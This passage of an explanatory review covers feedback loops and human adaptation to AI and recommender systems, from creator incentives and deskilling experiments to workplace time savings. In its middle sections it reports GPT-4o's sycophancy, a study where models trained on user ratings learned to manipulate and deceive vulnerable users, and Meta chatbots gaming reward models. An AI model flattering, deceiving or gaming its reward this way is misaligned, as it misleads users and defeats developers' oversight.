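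Steering doesn't always make the data less useful. A like that means "show me more of this" is a poor record of enjoyment, but it may be a better guide to what to recommend next. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* describes a model by Haupt and colleagues in which new users deliberately exaggerate their tastes, which helps the system tell different kinds of user apart. Steering causes the most trouble when only some people use likes this way, or when people steer for opposite reasons, because the platform can't tell what a given like means.

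### What creators make once they know what pays

Creators of videos and posts adapt too. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for recommendations by improving their content, by using tricks such as misleading headlines, or both. Ranking by expected engagement would produce the most engagement if the content never changed. The paper proves that once creators have adjusted, this ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. In that case, a platform that switched from ranking by quality to ranking by engagement would have an offset share above 1.

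In the same model, the average quality of content falls when tricks become harder to use. One likely reason is that a creator who relies on clickbait also has to offer something worthwhile, or viewers will leave.

Creators may also stop trying if the system ignores quality. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers a system that gives viewers their favourite category of content regardless of quality. Suppose ten cooking channels share 100 viewers, each worth $1 to the channel that gets them. A good video costs $5 to make for five skilled creators and $25 for the other five. If the system shares viewers equally, every channel gets ten whether its videos are good or not, so nobody pays for quality. If it recommends only good videos, the skilled creators get 20 viewers each and make videos just good enough to qualify. The others drop out, because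 a sixth channel would earn only about $17 from a good video that costs it $25.

A platform that tested the first system on its existing videos would see a real gain, since cooking fans would get more cooking, but it would miss the later drop in quality. Related models suggest that the decline can be gradual. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2023), creators put in little effort in later periods under two standard learning algorithms, and algorithms that punish low-quality content do better. In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024), which looks at how much creators produce, showing viewers some less predictable content can reduce satisfaction a little now, but it gives more creators an audience and a reason to keep posting.

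Field research confirms that creators respond, but it provides less evidence about the effect on viewers. Cen and colleagues cite studies of how creators change what they post and how often, including a 2020 study by Arriagada and Ibáñez whose title quotes the rule that "you need at least one picture daily, if not, you're dead". More frequent posting could give viewers more choice or more filler, and counting posts doesn't distinguish between the two.

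### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

Training chatbots on users' ratings can create the same kind of loop. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April, four days after the release began.

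Developers train such a model partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

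The checks before release mostly looked good too. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, including most of those about behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not on their list of things to check. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

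This was mainly a case of a poor proxy. People tend to reward an answer that agrees with them, so a thumbs-up was an unreliable sign of a good answer before anyone changed how they used ChatGPT. The problem became clear within days, which left little time for users to adapt. OpenAI doesn't report that ratings rose and then fell back, the pattern we would expect if adaptation had erased a gain.

Adaptation made the failure more serious. OpenAI noted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone choosing a title for an essay. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users might eventually have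 tired of the flattery and rated it lower, but OpenAI reversed the change too soon to tell. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and neither gives figures for the ratings or for how much more sycophantic the model had become.

### Training on users' reactions

Before this episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) had already shown that user ratings could teach a model worse habits than flattery. Language models trained on ratings from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

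Evidence from real users came from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart emoji. They then used its predictions as one of three reward signals, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tried two weights for the heart signal in a live A/B test.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
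|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from another model, which Meta had trained on expert raters' preferences. People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, as the "bye" column shows. It sometimes said goodbye in reply to a greeting, and sometimes several times in a row. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

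The 28% increase amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, because only about one reply in a thousand got a heart to begin with. Han and colleagues chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, but that correlation was observed with the old chatbot. Once the model is trained to attract hearts, a user may leave one in response to a warm goodbye and have no more reason to return than before. The live test measured hearts, so it couldn't show whether users who gave more of them were still more likely to return.

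A later Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes a longer series of updates to chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions, each trained partly on conversations with earlier ones. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest increase was a 19.4% rise in how much active users engaged.

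The exception was version 12. During training, Meta used a *reward model*, which scores replies in place of a human judge. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. On prompts from Meta's own testers, the rate was only 43.7%. Active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to get high scores from the reward model, partly, it seems, by using far more emojis. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning that a version may be exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

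Nie and colleagues also explain why they no longer train directly on thumbs-up ratings. Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, but often give one to a polite farewell. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore favours long answers and flattery. Meta still uses the predictions to help select training examples, where they are harder to exploit.

Their results also show how quickly data from such a loop go out of date. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 agreed with human raters on 72.5% of comparisons from that period, but on only 57.2% of those from the next batch in October. In another test, a chatbot that Meta trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version got 10.6% more engagement from active users than one trained on prompts from older versions. Changes in users' habits may explain part of these differences,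 but the chatbot and the replies that raters compared were also changing.

A chatbot can also relearn old quirks from the conversations it trains on. In one experiment, researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations. Some of those messages would have come from previous versions of the chatbot, so a quirk can pass from one version to the next even after developers stop rewarding it.

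### Deployed systems and simulations

The strongest evidence from deployed systems concerns single steps of the feedback loop. The Chinese experiment shows that a small change in ranking can alter behaviour for weeks. Meta's tests show that training on a reaction produces more of that reaction, while other measures of quality can fall. They also show that a reward model's score can rise while real engagement drops. OpenAI's experience shows that an A/B test can miss a serious fault, though this evidence includes no numbers. The best evidence that people deliberately steer their recommendations comes from a laboratory-style experiment, and survey answers suggest that the habit is common outside the experiment.

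The larger claims still rest on simulations and theory. These include the claim that repeated retraining makes people more alike without making them happier, the proof that ranking by engagement can reduce engagement once creators adapt, and the finding that chatbots learn to single out vulnerable users. All are plausible, but the result for the first has already changed depending on the measure used.

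None of the live studies provides an offset share. Meta's tests each lasted a week, long enough to catch a chatbot that says goodbye too often but too short to show whether people eventually lose interest in a more engaging one. Total engagement with the product grew over the nine months after launch, but Nie and colleagues say the new models don't account for all of that growth. The gains may therefore have lasted, or some of them may have faded while the product grew for other reasons.

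## Experiments on effort and skill when AI helps

Chatbots change as developers train them on users' reactions, and users may change too. A person with a capable assistant may try less hard, or practise less and so learn less. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, either response can lower output. Several randomised experiments have tested for both responses, mostly in sessions of about an hour or less.

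### Safer cars and riskier driving

The idea that protection makes people careless is much older than AI assistants. In 1975 the American economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety devices, such as seat belts, that US regulators had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that the rules had not reduced deaths at all, which is an offset share of about 1. He argued that buyers would have wanted safer cars anyway, and that better-protected drivers took more risks, an effect now known as *risk compensation*. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars while more pedestrians died.

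Later studies found offsets of different sizes, and the size seems to depend on the device. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat-belt use and road deaths across US states and found that belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that people who wore them drove less carefully. In 2006 Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering found that airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster. One possible reason for the difference is that better brakes, unlike belts, help a driver who wants to go faster, but that wouldn't explain the airbags. A full offset is therefore possible, but not the general rule that Peltzman's result suggested.

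The car safety studies measured accidents with the safety device still in the car. Most of the AI experiments test people after taking the AI away, so they measure a loss in unaided performance, which may or may not matter later, rather than the share of the AI's gain that adaptation offsets.

### Learning to code with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once, by completing two tasks. The study came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write correct code for both tasks on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had to finish the tasks as fast as they could, within 35 minutes, and then take a quiz without AI.

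The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, but they also report it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. By either measure, the AI group scored roughly a quarter lower. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which is large for an educational experiment.

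The lack of a clear speed-up is partly due to the study's design. All the AI users finished the second task, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, so the time they would have needed is unknown. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI users were significantly faster because many of the others got stuck on basic Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone syntax hints, which removed a problem that the chatbot would have solved.

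AI users probably did worse on the quiz because they had less practice fixing errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. People without AI also more often had to fix errors that required an understanding of Trio, and the gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding faults in code. But participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, and none of them needed Trio for their jobs, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a working programmer would lose over months.

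### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate AI's effect on learning from its effect on effort. They ran three online experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. About half the participants, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

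| Last three problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control group) | Skipped (AI group / control group) | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm because its screening kept more weak participants in the AI group. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. The second experiment screened people with a pretest that nobody could use AI for, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant. The reading experiment also used a pretest,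 with only one question, and found significant differences in both solving and skipping.

We calculated the last column from their averages. Giving up seems to explain only part of the gap, because AI users also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted. The estimate is rough because people tend to skip the problems they find hardest.

Liu and colleagues see the skipping as a loss of persistence, but it could also be a reaction to suddenly losing the AI. In the later experiments, they tried to allow for this by giving the control group a sidebar and removing that too, but it held only old solutions or general tips, which are easier to do without. Online workers on a flat fee also have little reason to struggle with fractions, and someone taking an exam might persist more. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so they don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

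Easier access also seems to increase use, as it does on roads. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse when they worked alone again. The second finding is only a correlation, because people who struggle with puzzles are more likely to ask.

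### School mathematics and a more careful tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The students came from about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used hints written by teachers and avoided giving the solution.

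Students with GPT Base solved more practice problems than the textbook group. They did 17% worse than that group when they later worked without the chatbot, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the same paper. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm.

This is the best evidence that the design of an AI system matters, because the researchers decided who got which version. The practice results were misleading. A school that judged GPT Base by the number of practice problems solved would have adopted it, and its students would have learned less.

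### Experiments in which learning improved

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in Vermont, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the students, chosen at random, could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who hadn't had access got 56.3% of the questions right, and those who had did 6.7 percentage points better (0.27 standard deviations). A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Only about two-thirds of the students with access used it, so the effect on users was probably larger. AI access also led to more cheating on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

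The results may differ from the coding study's because the AI took over a different part of the work. Programmers learn Trio by writing and fixing Trio code, which the chatbot did for them. The Middlebury test covered facts and concepts, which students learn mainly by reading, and students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. They might have done worse on a test of essay drafting. But a week later, the students who had used AI wrote slightly clearer and more relevant essays without it, which is some evidence against this.

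Help also tends to improve learning when people can't use it to skip the work. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although the two groups with hints did not differ significantly.

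Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The loss in the Turkish school, which they put at 0.19, is one of the exceptions. But many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors or teacher-led lessons, so the average is much stronger evidence that AI can help people learn than it is of what happens when students facing a homework deadline have a standard chatbot.

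### Ways of using AI that preserved skill

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted most of them into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
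| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The last three groups did about as well as people without AI, or better, but saved little time. Those who handed everything to the AI saved a few minutes but learned much less. The third group was the slowest and learned the least. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so thinking about the code seems to matter more than time spent on it.

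The other experiments show a similar pattern. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. At Middlebury, students who used AI mainly to explain things kept their gains a week later. Those who had it write for them produced better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

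People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the results don't show that anyone can avoid the harm by asking for explanations. In the fractions experiment, some participants had access to AI but said they never used it. They solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group solved 77% under nearly the same conditions. The most likely reason is that these participants were better at fractions or more motivated. Programmers who ask about concepts may also be more skilled or motivated than those who don't.

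Records from competitive programming raise the same problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that the study links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests. The study suggests that elite programmers use AI to support their practice, while others use it to replace practice. Alternatively, talented people may improve quickly however they use AI.

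GPT Tutor is stronger evidence because students didn't choose it. It also doesn't rely on users' self-control, which seems limited. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and in the next pilot about 25% did despite explicit warnings.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors with decades of practice have less to learn, but they could still lose skill or pay less attention. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen, and the clinics used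 it on some days but not others.

Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A randomised trial would have kept some doctors away from AI during the same months, so that any other change would have affected both groups. Without that comparison, other changes that winter can look like effects of AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for things the clinics hadn't recorded, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

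The doctors also seem to have been busier. The study covers 795 examinations before the change and 1,382 after it, including those with AI, so hurry may explain part of the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. She adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group. She also doubts that the result applies to American doctors, whose target detection rate is 35%. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were too rare for this to be certain.

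A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
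| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Their apparent lasting gain, a later rate of 36.3%, disappears once the analysis allows for differences between the doctors. The three with the lowest rates before AI did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last period, which raised the group's average.

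The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. A three-year Japanese study also found that detection without AI held up after AI was introduced, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. However, the doctors may have improved with time, which could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal that still needs confirmation, which seems right.

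### When lost skill cancels the gain

A fall in unassisted performance cancels the benefit only if people must sometimes work without the AI or check what it produces. The Turkish students' lessons were meant to teach them to work unaided. Measured by what they can do alone, GPT Base had an offset share above 1, because it helped them practise but left them worse at mathematics. Liu and colleagues add that later subjects depend on basic skills, so a student who can't handle fractions will also struggle with algebra.

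For doctors, the answer depends on how often the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that is the gain whenever AI is on, and that the Polish drop of 6 points is a true effect whenever it is off.

| Examinations with AI | Change in overall detection rate (percentage points) | Offset share |
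|---|---|---|
| 100% | +8.1 | 0 |
| 90% | +6.7 | 0.08 |
| 53% (as in the Polish study after AI arrived) | +1.5 | 0.65 |
| 25% | −2.5 | 2.2 |

On these figures, patients overall do better if the AI is on for more than about 43% of examinations. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, since doctors who seldom use AI have less chance to come to depend on it. But the assumed gain may be too large, because the doctors who worked without AI in some trials may already have become used to it, which would make AI look better by comparison. If all of them had lost 6 points, the real gain compared with before AI would be only 2.1 points, and the clinics would need to use AI in about three-quarters of examinations to break even.

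If the AI is always on, its gains can easily survive users working less carefully, though the lost care still matters when the AI makes mistakes. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had breast screening with or without AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Even if they looked less closely at some scans, they found more cancers overall.

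The average can hide how people perform when the AI is wrong. Sánchez also reviews experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. This is the closest parallel to Peltzman's drivers, because when a reader relaxes, the harm falls on someone else, the patient. The size of the offset depends on how often the AI fails and how many of its errors a careful person would have caught.

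A programmer who will never write Trio code by hand again loses little by not learning it, unless they have to find faults in code that an AI has written. The AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind in finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of skill to be larger with coding agents, which do more of the work alone and leave people less to practise on. But agents also make it less likely that anyone will need to write the code unaided, so checking the AI's work may become the main reason to keep the skill.

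## What happens to time saved at work

A worker who uses AI may lose skill over months but notices the time saved at once. If a weekly report that used to take two hours now takes one, the worker might go home an hour earlier, write a second report, or spend the hour improving the first. Checking the AI's figures might use up the hour instead. If the worker sends out two reports, colleagues have to find time to read both.

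The offset share depends on the firm's target metric. Suppose a worker uses the time saved on one report to write another. The gain remains if the metric is the time needed to write a report, but the offset share is 1 if the metric is the length of the working week, even though the firm now has an extra report.

### What Danish workers did with the time

The largest study of this question, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark to official records of their pay, hours and occupations. They worked in 11 fields where chatbots looked especially useful, such as software development, marketing, law and teaching. They answered the survey in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

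People who had used a chatbot at work saved about 3% of their working hours on average, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Marketing staff saved 6.1% and teachers 0.7%. These figures are rough because the survey recorded time saved in broad bands. People can also misjudge the saving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this in an experiment with software developers.

| What users did with the time they saved | Share of users who saved time |
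|---|---|
| Other tasks | 85% |
| More time on the same task | 29% |
| Breaks | 7% |
| Leisure | 6% |

People could choose more than one answer, and the shares are percentages of people, not of minutes. Someone who spent 50 of the saved minutes on other tasks and ten on a coffee break would appear in two rows. Even so, few people used any of the saved time to rest. More time on the same task could mean more output or higher standards, and about half of all users said that chatbots had improved the quality of their work.

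Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. About 8% of users had taken on new kinds of task because of chatbots where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with about 17% where employers did. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the AI's output or making sure that people used it ethically and within the rules. Another quarter involved fitting AI into the firm's way of working. This integration work may fade once firms have adapted, but somebody will have to check the output for as long as AI makes mistakes.

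About 4% of people who had never used a chatbot at work also reported extra work because of AI, and among teachers the figure was 10%. Most of the teachers' extra work was monitoring and responding to students' use of AI, so the time a student saves on homework can create work for a teacher.

Humlum and Vestergaard looked for effects on pay and hours by comparing chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Users earned 4–9% more, but they already did before the release. Afterward, neither their earnings nor their recorded hours changed relative to those of non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The results were similar for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

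A limit of 2% rules out pay rising in full proportion to a 3% time saving, but pay could still have risen by 1.5%. The study's earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), ruled out effects above 1% and estimated that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. The 2026 update adds six months of records but makes weaker claims about the size of any effect.

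The hours come from tax data, which probably wouldn't show whether someone on a full-time contract started leaving early on Fridays or answering messages at night. So the steady hours are consistent with the survey answers but don't prove them. The study also can't show whether firms produced more, because its revenue data end in 2022.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This doesn't show that chatbots raised their earnings, because people often change occupation for better pay and the comparison group was not made up of people who switched without AI.

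### Email, meetings and documents

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms using software logs, which record what people do on their computers and so don't rely on memory as surveys do. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. Microsoft ran this trial of its own product between September 2023 and October 2024, and each firm took part for six months.

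| Hours per week, except the last row | Before | Effect of getting Copilot | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Work in Word | 1.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | no clear change | no clear change |

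Regular users are people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The effect on them is larger than the average effect on everyone who got Copilot, partly because many of those people seldom opened it. In the final two months, only about 37% used it in a typical week.

The email result is convincing. Firms assigned the licences at random, the drop in email time appeared within a month and lasted throughout the trial, and people still replied to about as many conversations as before. Some of the drop may come from how time is logged. A session starts when someone opens an email, so a person who reads Copilot's summary instead of the emails may appear to spend less time on email than they do.

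The lack of change in meetings is more surprising, because people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, suggests that summaries make meetings more useful, so people may move more work into them, such as brainstorming, which would be induced demand. But the fuller analysis found little change in the kinds of meeting people attended. It favours the simpler explanation that people can clear their own inbox faster without asking anyone but can't shorten a meeting alone. The companion report also says that people with Copilot created modestly more documents, while the fuller analysis found an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

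The trial didn't measure where most of the 1.3 hours saved each week went. The estimated changes in meetings and Word add up to about 0.2 hours a week, and either change could be zero. Almost a quarter of the drop in email time came outside working hours, so part of the gain may have become free time.

The trial also shows what happens when one person gets the tool and most colleagues don't, since the typical participant had only one close colleague with a Copilot licence. If a whole firm can draft emails in seconds, people may send more of them, and everyone's inbox may fill up again. Participants with more Copilot users around them showed no clear difference, but even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average.

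### Evidence of longer and busier days

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used time diaries that Americans kept between 2004 and 2023, and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI came to work longer hours and have less leisure. The effect was stronger in competitive markets, where workers have less power to keep the benefits of their higher productivity.

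The two studies measure different things, so this result may not contradict the Danish one. Diaries can capture unpaid work at home that tax records miss. But exposure means that AI could help with a job, not that the worker used it, and the diaries cover only about a year after ChatGPT's release. The Danish study is therefore better evidence about the effect of using chatbots, while the diaries are a better record of how long people worked.

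Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, studied one American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed employees on site two days a week from April to December 2025 and held about 40 interviews with staff in areas such as engineering and design. They found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, "often without being asked to do so" (quoted in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken*, 2026).

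One reason is that AI makes tasks easier to start. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the researchers' description of people who ran several AI agents at once, revived jobs they had long put off, or wrote code by hand while AI produced another version. The extra tasks resemble induced traffic, and each one needs attention again when the AI finishes. Willison says he finds the extra productivity in his own work exhausting.

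Interviews and observation are good for showing how work changes, but they can't measure how much longer people worked because of AI. Employees at a technology company may also be unusually keen to try new tools, or may have had a demanding year for reasons unrelated to AI.

The study conflicts most directly with the Copilot trial, in which people spent less time on email outside working hours. Both results could be true, because the trial's assistant mainly helped with existing messages and documents, while the technology company's staff had AI agents that could take on new projects. Email logs would also not show an evening spent supervising such agents. The Copilot result is stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns an older and more limited tool. Overall, AI does not seem to have shortened the working week much, and it has probably made work more intense for some people,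 but none of these studies shows whether it has lengthened the average working day.

### Cover letters on a freelance platform

In all these cases, one person can save an hour without harming anyone else, but job applicants who use the same tool are competing for the same job. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. In April 2023, the site added a tool that writes the letter at the click of a button. They analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

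Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how well each letter fitted the job, for example by judging whether the applicant had read the details. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a letter usually got a higher score. Applicants who put in more effort were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. A well-fitted letter was therefore a *signal*, meaning something that takes enough effort that it helps an employer tell good applicants from weak ones. Writing one took only a minute or two, but many applicants didn't bother.

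The AI tool broke this connection. Its letters scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters sent before ChatGPT, and applicants who spent more time when using the tool tended to get lower scores. In the later period, a high score no longer predicted a five-star job.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications an employer considered (estimate) | 12 | 17 |
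| Average time spent on an application (minutes) | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a clearly better letter | $26 | $15 |
| Chance that an application wins, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |
| Chance that a job leads to a hire, relative to before | 1 | 0.97 |

Applicants saved about a quarter of the time on each application, but more than twice as many people applied for each job. Together, they spent about 43 minutes per job before ChatGPT and about 68 minutes afterwards. If the number of applications had stayed the same, the total would have fallen to 31 minutes. The offset share would be about 3 if AI caused all the extra applications.

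AI probably didn't cause all of the extra applications. The later period had 46% more applicants, and each sent 23% more applications, while the number of jobs was 17% lower, partly because the period was shorter. Easier letter-writing may have attracted some of the new applicants, but others would have applied anyway. By our calculation, AI increased the total time spent on applications only if it caused at least half of the extra ones.

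Employers also had more applications to read. Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 within a few minutes. They looked at five more applications per job than before, but skipped a larger share.

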